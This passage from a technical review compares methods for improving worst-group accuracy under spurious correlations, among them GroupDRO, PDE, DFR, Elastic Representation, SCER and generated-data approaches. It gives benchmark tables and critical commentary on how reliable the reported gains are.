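| JTT | 68.3 / 91.9 | 57.4 / 83.6 | 55.8 / 88.8 |
| SPARE | 80.5 / 90.3 | 61.6 / 76.5 | 62.2 / 80.3 |
| EIIL | 78.9 / 90.2 | 64.9 / 77.3 | 65.9 / 76.1 |
| SSA | 78.7 / 93.4 | 64.4 / 75.5 | 68.7 / 83.9 |
| DFR | 81.9 / 92.5 | 66.5 / 80.0 | 67.3 / 79.9 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 82.7 / 92.8 | 69.9 / 79.1 | 69.9 / 79.1 |
| GroupDRO | 78.9 / 92.7 | 67.1 / 75.1 | 65.5 / 78.2 |
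| PDE | 84.3 / 92.2 | 70.1 / 78.7 | 67.6 / 77.7 |

PDE and group-balanced sampling have the best worst-group accuracy. PDE's leads of 1.6 and 0.2 points on the first two datasets are within run-to-run variation, but group-balanced sampling leads by 2.3 points on SpuCoSun, more than such variation would explain. However, group-balanced sampling has the same pair of figures on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, which may be a copying error. Even so, PDE gained little here over group-balanced sampling, which has no additional settings.

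Group-balanced sampling beat GroupDRO by 2.8 to 4.4 points on these datasets. Joshi and colleagues say it was better on every dataset, but GroupDRO was 0.8 points ahead on CelebA. They suspect that constantly changing weights make training harder when there are many groups. By the end of training on SpuCoSun, GroupDRO had given very different weights to small groups of equal size in the same class. This could lead it to overfit one of those groups instead of learning what the whole class has in common.

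On the version of SpuCoSun with an easier spurious feature, the differences in worst-group accuracy shrink to a few points. DFR reached 68.2%, SPARE 66.3%, PDE 66.0%, GroupDRO 64.7% and group-balanced sampling 64.4%. SPARE did as well as the methods that need a group label for every training image.

Joshi and colleagues also report that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widens as the number of groups grows. Averaged over the eight methods other than ERM, the gap is 3 to 7 points on the two datasets with four groups, 13 on the two with eight and 15 on the one with 16. They point out that the datasets differ in other ways too. Measurement noise also explains part of the trend, because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. SpuCoSun, the dataset with 16 groups, has about 250 test images per group. If a model's true accuracy were 75% on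 every group, its lowest measured accuracy would be about 70% on average.

In the study, the worst hyperparameter combination within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the best combination's worst-group accuracy on every dataset. On UrbanCars, careful hyperparameter selection improved on the results that Li and colleagues (2023) had reported for the same methods by an average of 23% and by up to 37%. They had concluded that reducing reliance on one spurious feature tends to increase reliance on another, but weak tuning may have exaggerated this problem.

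Careful selection takes the most computation for methods that infer groups, because each trial requires inferring new groups and training a new model. Joshi and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 times as much computation as for other methods. They suggest scoring the inferred groups on group-labelled validation data before training the final model. The accuracy of the inferred groups correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy, though less so for SPARE.

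The best method still varied by dataset when Zhu and colleagues used better pretrained features from the larger CLIP model. GroupDRO did best on Waterbirds, and PPA did best on CelebA.

### When the small group itself changes

All these tests assume that a group looks the same in training and testing. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) drop that assumption in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* by changing the smallest group in three datasets.

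- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in testing.
- In CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in training and all wear glasses in testing.
- In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the spurious feature is whether the digit is red or green. The test images in one small group are rotated by 90 degrees.

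They also propose a method for this problem, hierarchical DRO, which extends GroupDRO. Let $z(x)$ be the input to the network's last layer, $h$ the last layer itself and $q_g$ GroupDRO's group weights. The method minimises

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\; \max_{\|z' - z(x_i)\| \le \varepsilon_g} \ell\big(h(z'), y_i\big), \qquad \varepsilon_g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

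Each training step first moves an example's features a short distance, up to a radius $\varepsilon_g$ set for its group, in the direction that raises the loss most. It then updates the group weights and the network as GroupDRO does, using the altered features. Small groups get a larger radius because a few examples may represent the rest of the group poorly. In Waterbirds, the radius is 7.9 times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. For small movements, altering the features adds a penalty to the loss of about $\varepsilon_g$ times the size of the loss gradient with respect to the features.

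$\varepsilon$ is hard to choose because the future change is unknown. Jo and colleagues order each group's training examples by similarity, hold out the fifth at either end, and pick the value that works best on the held-out minority examples. For a group of 56 images, each held-out fifth contains only about 11.

The table gives the results, with standard deviations over three runs. DFR uses only training data here to keep the comparison fair. The worst-group figures for ordinary test data on Waterbirds and CelebA come from earlier papers, except those for hierarchical DRO.

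| Dataset | Method | Worst group, ordinary test | Worst group, changed test | Average, changed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | GroupDRO | 73.1% | 65.9 ± 8.2% | 74.0% |
| | DFR | 59.8% | 28.0 ± 4.9% | 47.8% |
| | PDE | 72.6% | 65.3 ± 11.1% | 71.3% |
| | Hierarchical DRO | 73.6% | 71.8 ± 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.6% | 91.7 ± 0.3% | 94.9% |
| | DFR | 90.2% | 89.2 ± 1.5% | 96.3% |
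| | PDE | 90.3% | 84.4 ± 4.6% | 92.0% |
| | Hierarchical DRO | 90.8% | 93.7 ± 0.2% | 94.6% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 89.3% | 59.8 ± 3.2% | 92.4% |
| | DFR | 80.7% | 50.3 ± 3.5% | 90.5% |
| | PDE | 91.0% | 56.3 ± 11.2% | 91.6% |
| | Hierarchical DRO | 90.4% | 72.1 ± 2.0% | 91.3% |

On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of GroupDRO, DFR and PDE falls by 30 to 35 points when the people pictured wear glasses, while their average accuracy barely changes. The worst-group accuracy of Hierarchical DRO falls by 18 points. The exact figures are uncertain because blond men with glasses are rare, but the drops are far larger than any difference between the methods on the standard test.

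GroupDRO appears to improve on Waterbirds under the change in species because Jo and colleagues also corrected the labels of three landbird species that the original dataset counts as waterbirds. With corrected labels and no change in species, GroupDRO reached 94.1%, so the change lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. The corrections alone seem to add about 3.5 points, as much as PDE's lead over GroupDRO in the table by Deng and colleagues. Ranking methods by small differences around 90% on the original Waterbirds labels may partly favor those that reproduce wrong labels.

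These runs also test PDE independently of its developers. On ordinary Colored MNIST, PDE came within half a point of GroupDRO. Both were close to the ceiling, which is about 75% because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. On the changed datasets, PDE was never ahead of GroupDRO, and its results varied much more between runs. One possible reason is that PDE's warm-up depends on the few examples in the smallest group, which are unrepresentative of that group in this test.

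Tuning could be another reason. Jo and colleagues searched learning rates up to 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CelebA, whereas Deng and colleagues used 0.01 for PDE on both. If the same limits applied to PDE, Jo and colleagues never ran it at its recommended learning rate. They also give no search ranges for warm-up length or expansion size.

### Very small datasets

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests the methods with far less data. Four of its five datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each small group. They include coloured squares, celebrity photographs and tissue samples from two hospitals. The fifth has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of growth.

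The study compares GroupDRO and DFR with three methods based on explainable AI, which tries to identify what a model's decisions depend on. Two find the direction in feature space that corresponds to the spurious feature, and either remove it or penalise the model for responding to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works in four steps.

1. For each image, generate a slightly altered version that changes the model's decision.
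2. Ask a teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, whether the true class has changed too.
3. If it has not, the alteration affected only a spurious feature. Add the altered image to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain or fine-tune the model, and repeat if necessary.

In Waterbirds, such an image might show a waterbird whose background has changed from water to land. CFKD thus creates new examples for small groups, even empty ones, whereas GroupDRO and DFR need at least some examples of every group.

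The methods based on explainable AI generally did better than GroupDRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent. But the conditions were unfavourable to the two older methods. DFR had at most eight images per group to balance with, and the networks had no pretraining, which DFR needed to do well on Waterbirds. The researchers applied GroupDRO to an already biased model instead of using it from the start. CFKD also received the teacher's judgement on individual images, and one of the study's two authors helped develop it.

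If a small group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Many combinations of settings will tie, and one image can change which model scores best.

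## When does combining methods help?

Most of the methods compared so far change how much each group counts in training. Adding a method that changes the features could, in principle, improve any of them. Wen, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Elastic Representation* (2025) by adding the same penalty to ERM and to four train-once methods.

### A penalty on the features

Let $Z$ be the matrix of last-layer features, with one row per example, and $W$ the weights of the last layer. The objective is

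$$\min_{W,Z}\; \mathcal{L}(W,Z) + \lambda_1 \|Z\|_* + \lambda_2 \|Z\|_F^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the underlying method, such as ERM or GroupDRO. Both penalties depend only on the singular values $\sigma_k$ of $Z$, which measure the size of the features along a set of perpendicular directions:

$$\|Z\|_* = \sum_k \sigma_k, \qquad \|Z\|_F^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

Penalizing the nuclear norm $\|Z\|_*$ pushes every singular value down with the same force, so small ones reach zero and the network uses fewer directions. Wen and colleagues expect this to remove spurious features because they assume that core features predict the label better. But the penalty may also remove some core features.

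Penalising the squared Frobenius norm $\|Z\|_F^2$ shrinks each singular value in proportion to its size, so it rarely brings any to zero. Singular values of 3 and 1 have the same nuclear norm as 2 and 2, but their squared Frobenius norm is 10 instead of 8. The Frobenius penalty therefore favours keeping several directions.

Wen and colleagues motivate the second penalty with the elastic net, a regression method that penalises both the absolute and the squared size of the weights. Suppose two features have a correlation of ρ, and regression without a penalty gives them weights $0 < \hat\theta_1 < \hat\theta_2$. The penalised regression keeps both features only if $\lambda_1$ is below

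$$c = \frac{(1+\lambda_2-\rho^2)\,\hat\theta_1 + \lambda_2\rho\,\hat\theta_2}{1+\lambda_2-\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.9 and weights of 0.4 and 0.6, this threshold is 0.76 for the absolute penalty alone and 0.91 with $\lambda_2$ = 0.5. At $\lambda_1$ = 0.8, the absolute penalty alone gives weights of 0 and 0.16, while the two penalties together give 0.046 and 0.079. If the correlation between the features later no longer holds, the model with only the absolute penalty cannot use the feature it dropped.

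This result is about weights, and it does not carry over directly to the feature matrix. For two feature columns of unit length, scaled by $a$ and $b$, the nuclear norm is

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

If the features are uncorrelated, this equals $a + b$, like the absolute penalty. If they are perfectly correlated, it equals $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which already favours keeping both. The argument for the second penalty therefore depends on the experiments.

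### Five methods with and without the penalty

The table gives accuracy in percent without the penalty and with both of its parts. The worst-group figures include the standard deviations Wen and colleagues report. Wen and colleagues did not test upweighting on CivilComments because they had no published baseline for it.

| Method | Dataset | Worst group, without | Worst group, with | Average, without | Average, with |
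|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Waterbirds | 70.0 ± 2.3 | 79.8 ± 0.7 | 97.1 | 89.5 |
| | CelebA | 45.0 ± 1.5 | 52.6 ± 1.4 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| | CivilComments | 58.2 ± 2.8 | 60.5 ± 1.6 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Upweighting | Waterbirds | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 89.1 ± 0.5 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| | CelebA | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 90.2 ± 0.7 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Subsampling | Waterbirds | 86.9 ± 2.3 | 88.7 ± 0.3 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| | CelebA | 86.1 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 0.3 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
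| | CivilComments | 64.7 ± 7.8 | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 83.7 | 82.1 |
| GroupDRO | Waterbirds | 86.7 ± 0.6 | 88.8 ± 0.7 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| | CelebA | 86.3 ± 1.1 | 91.4 ± 1.0 | 90.5 | 92.8 |
| | CivilComments | 69.4 ± 0.9 | 70.5 ± 0.5 | 89.6 | 79.0 |
| PDE | Waterbirds | 90.3 ± 0.3 | 90.4 ± 0.2 | 92.4 | 91.6 |
| | CelebA | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 91.4 ± 0.5 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| | CivilComments | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 71.7 ± 0.2 | 86.3 | 80.7 |

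Adding the penalty raises worst-group accuracy in all 14 comparisons, and the best results come from combining it with GroupDRO or PDE. Wen and colleagues report an average gain of 6.6 points for ERM and note that simpler methods gain more. From the table, the average gain is 4.0 points for upweighting, 3.8 for subsampling, 2.8 for GroupDRO and 0.2 for PDE.

With three runs per method, the gain exceeds two standard errors for ERM and GroupDRO on both Waterbirds and CelebA, and for subsampling on CelebA. No gain on CivilComments does. Subsampling's 6.1-point gain there is only 1.4 standard errors because its runs without the penalty varied so much. The deviations for upweighting without the penalty match the sampling error from the limited number of test images, so they do not measure variation between runs. Measured against that sampling error, upweighting's 6.9-point gain on CelebA is about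 1.9 standard errors.

Wen and colleagues ran only the versions with the Elastic Representation penalty and copied most baselines from earlier papers, so the reported gains include the effect of any differences in set-up. The one baseline they ran themselves was ERM with an ordinary penalty on the last layer's weights. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.9%, which means Elastic Representation accounts for only 0.9 of the 9.8 points gained. Its average accuracy was 89.7%, so the apparent drop from 97.1% probably also reflects the set-up or a different way of averaging. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was only 44.8%, 7.8 points below that of Elastic Representation.

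Adding the Frobenius norm to the nuclear norm also helped most for ERM on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 44.1% to 52.6%, although the results with the nuclear norm alone varied widely. In the other 13 cases, the average gain was 0.6 points.

Some gains in worst-group accuracy came with much larger losses in average accuracy. On CivilComments, GroupDRO gained 1.1 points of worst-group accuracy and lost 10.6 points of average accuracy, while PDE gained 0.2 and lost 5.6. Wen and colleagues prove that the penalty does little harm on data like the training data, but their proof covers only linear regression with enough examples. The rise in GroupDRO's average accuracy on CelebA is doubtful, because Deng and colleagues report 92.9% for the baseline, compared with 90.5% in this table.

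Another experiment suggests that the penalty works more by rebalancing classes than by favoring core features. On CelebA, stronger penalties raised accuracy for blond people and lowered it for everyone else. When Wen and colleagues cut the non-blond groups to about 1%, the trend reversed, so the penalty helped whichever class was rare. That would explain why it adds almost nothing to PDE, which already trains on nearly balanced data.

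### Inferred groups followed by GroupDRO

When group labels are missing, one method can infer the groups and another can use them. GroupDRO is a common choice for the second step, but it may be a poor one. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier whose output $\hat y_s$ should track the spurious feature. They compare the training data with a second dataset that has different group proportions, such as the validation set, and minimise

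$$H(y, \hat y_s) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat y_s)\,\|\,P_{\text{second}}(y \mid \hat y_s)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the training data, which is low when $\hat y_s$ agrees with the label. The second measures how much the relation between $\hat y_s$ and the label changes between the two datasets. A core feature's relation to the label would be stable, so the second term steers the classifier towards the background.

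They then gave the same inferred groups to four methods.

| Second step | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | 83.5% | 86.1% |
| Oversampling | 84.1% | 87.2% |
| Blending images across groups | 86.3% | 89.4% |

GroupDRO also came last with the three other sets of inferred groups they tried. With true group labels, it reached 89.9% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, so errors in the inferred groups lowered its accuracy by 9.7 and 5.1 points. Blending's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on Waterbirds and did not change on CelebA. Han and Zou suggest that many errors are harmless for blending. For example, their classifier mistakes some short-haired women for men, but mixing photographs of these women with those of long-haired women still weakens the cue.

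A softer assignment is another way to limit the damage. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, give each example a probability $\gamma_{ig}$ of belonging to group $g$, and apply GroupDRO to the weighted losses

$$L_g = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \gamma_{ig}}.$$

If a landbird image has a 70% chance of showing land, 0.7 of it counts towards landbirds on land and 0.3 towards landbirds on water.

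Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, join the two steps in a pair of nested problems.

- The inner problem fits the last layer by GroupDRO on the soft groups. A setting η controls how far the group weights can move away from equality.
- The outer problem adjusts the earlier layers, the group predictor and η to lower the worst group's loss on a small validation set with group labels. A further term keeps the predicted group sizes realistic.

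The group predictor does not have to be accurate, as long as its assignments lead to a low validation loss. Shen and colleagues tested the method on datasets in which the smallest group changes between training and testing, as in the study by Jo, Kim and Chae. Compared with separate steps, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 64.3% to 71.7% on Colored MNIST, from 66.7% to 76.7% on CelebA and from 16.1% to 68.2% on CivilComments.

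Joining the steps may not be the main reason for the gains. In the same study, a bilevel version of GroupDRO that used true group labels, and so didn't need to infer groups, raised worst-group accuracy from 59.2% to 77.0% on CelebA and from 34.8% to 57.9% on CivilComments. Both bilevel methods fit the network's features to validation data that ordinary GroupDRO uses only for tuning. On Colored MNIST, this validation data includes the rotated digits of the test set. Shen and colleagues did not run the standard benchmarks, where they say existing methods already perform similarly.

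### New images and a new last layer

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses no group labels and combines added minority data with DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data.

1. Convert the training images into features with CLIP and cluster them within each class.
2. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce images for a given class and cluster.
3. Generate as many images as the training set contains, favouring rare clusters, and train ERM on the old and new images together.
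4. Generate a second set with equal numbers from each cluster, after merging near-duplicates, and retrain the last layer on it.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on MetaShift for each part of the combined method alone and for the parts together. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which the training cats appear with sofas and beds and the training dogs with benches and bikes. For the retrained layer, the table shows the best result from three set sizes.

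| Dataset | ERM | Added training images | New last layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2% | 77.5% | 88.6% | 89.5% |
| CelebA | 44.6% | 49.8% | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 70.3% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

On MetaShift, the two parts gain 6.1 and 9.2 points separately and 14.9 together, so their benefits hardly overlap. On Waterbirds, the added images gain 4.3 points alone but only 0.9 on top of a new last layer. MetaShift has just 1,024 training images, so its earlier layers may have more to learn from new data. The clusters also matter, since adding the same number of generated images without them changed worst-group accuracy by −2.7, −0.5 and +1.4 points.

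Luo and colleagues also report that retraining on generated data beat retraining on real balanced data on CelebA, by 82.6% to 62.8%. However, their version of DFR omitted the averaging and the penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and the original method reached 88.3%.

### Regularised embeddings

The method in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, called SCER, uses group labels to tell core from spurious directions, which Elastic Representation cannot do. It computes the average feature vector of each group. Differences between backgrounds within a class give a spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and differences between classes on the same background give a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. For a score with weights β and features with covariance Σ, SCER adds to a worst-group loss the term

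$$\lambda_{\text{spur}}\frac{\beta\cdot\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}} - \lambda_{\text{core}}\frac{\beta\cdot\Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}}.$$

The fractions $S$ and $C$ are the changes in the score, in standard deviations, when the background and the bird change, respectively. In the paper's simplified model, the worst-group error is usually $F(S/2 - C/2)$, where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $C$ = 3, reducing $S$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the error from 16% to 11%.

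On Colored MNIST, the gain over GroupDRO depends strongly on how rare the exceptions are.

| Colour agrees with the label in | GroupDRO, worst group | PDE, worst group | SCER, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.1% | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 72.7% | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| 95% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| 99% | 38.7% | 47.5% | 56.0% |

When one group was missing from training, SCER reached 59.6%, GroupDRO 44.1% and PDE 8.3%. Both halves of the term contribute, and at 95% agreement each half alone gave 71.6%. On MultiNLI, SCER led GroupDRO by only 0.8 points. Its 12.6-point lead on Waterbirds is weak evidence for SCER because it is measured against a GroupDRO result of 78.6%, far below what other studies report.

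The same paper tested Elastic Representation on three further datasets. Worst-group accuracy was 72.1% on MetaShift, compared with 85.6% for GroupDRO without it, 46.5% compared with 73.1% on Colored MNIST at 80% agreement, and 66.8% compared with 76.0% on MultiNLI. These results come from a competing method's developers, who may have tuned Elastic Representation less carefully, but they don't suggest that the penalty is safe to add everywhere.

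In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) found that two additions to training work better together: reconstructing partly hidden inputs alongside the main task, and penalising the absolute size of the shared features. Reconstruction alone did not consistently beat JTT, but the combination did. In their model, the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, and reconstruction relies more on features that vary more. With variances of 0.6 for the core feature and 0.1 for the spurious one, and added noise of variance 1, the best reconstruction weights are 0.62 and 0.52 respectively. A large network can still keep both features and use the spurious one for the main task, but the penalty makes them compete for limited capacity.

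### Does robust training learn better features?

If GroupDRO improved the features, retraining its last layer should give a better classifier than retraining ERM's. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with DFR. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) before and after retraining.

| First stage | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (four groups) |
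|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 → 91.1 | 44.0 → 89.4 | 67.5 → 72.6 | 61.0 → 78.8 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 67.7 → 91.3 | 49.1 → 85.4 | 62.0 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 79.3 |
| GroupDRO, stopped early | 90.7 → 89.9 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 73.5 → 73.3 | 80.4 → 77.3 |

Before retraining, GroupDRO leads ERM by 6 to 47 points. After retraining, it leads by 1.7 points on CelebA and 0.7 on MultiNLI, and trails by 1.2 and 1.5 points on the other two datasets. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that robust training mainly improves the last layer's weights, and that the features it learns are at most 1–2 points better than ERM's. Retraining also did not improve their best GroupDRO models, so the two methods seem to make the same correction.

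In their results, GroupDRO without any feature penalty reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA. Wen and colleagues' combination with Elastic Representation reached 88.8% and 91.4%, so it did better only on CelebA.

Using a better pretrained network improved the features more than switching from ERM to GroupDRO. On satellite images from five regions, retraining gave 41.6% with ERM features from a ResNet-50 and 42.5% with GroupDRO features. With ERM features from a ConvNeXt pretrained on more images, it gave 50.6%. On Waterbirds, a larger ConvNeXt reached 97.2%, although its pretraining data already included many of the bird species.

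### Must the parts act on different causes?

One hypothesis is that combining methods helps when they address different causes of poor group robustness, such as group imbalance and poor features, and adds little when both rebalance the same data. Results from GroupDRO followed by DFR support the second part of this hypothesis, as does Hill and colleagues' finding that retraining helps only if the second stage is better balanced than the first.

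Combining GroupDRO with regularisation provides the clearest support for the first half. In the CelebA experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, neither strong weight decay nor GroupDRO alone improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy, but together they more than doubled it, because weight decay limits memorisation and so lets the group weights take effect. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which upweights persistently hard groups when training a three-billion-parameter language model, fits this pattern. Stronger regularisation narrowed the range of group losses from 0.12 to 0.08, a reduction of a third, though the paper reports it as roughly a half. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also reports that class balancing and regularisation work better together than separately.

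Two results do not fit the idea that combining methods helps when they correct different problems. Mixture balancing combines two corrections for the same imbalance, but it beat each of them alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments because their side effects differ. Elastic Representation did not help PDE, although it should have if it does improve the features.

The theory by Deng and colleagues suggests a better version of the hypothesis. In their model, the spurious feature's early growth depends on the group imbalance multiplied by the cube of the feature's strength. If balancing removes the imbalance, weakening the feature adds nothing, even though the feature's strength is a separate cause. If some imbalance remains, halving the feature's strength cuts the remaining growth to an eighth. A second method should therefore help more when the first leaves more of the problem unsolved. This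 fits PDE's tiny gains from Elastic Representation and SCER's large gains when minority examples are very rare or missing.

The same pattern could arise because accurate methods have less room to improve. On Colored MNIST, wrong labels limit accuracy to about 75%, so SCER could not have gained much over GroupDRO at 80% agreement. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that runs each part alone, both together and neither, with equal tuning, on data where even the best single method is well below the accuracy limit.
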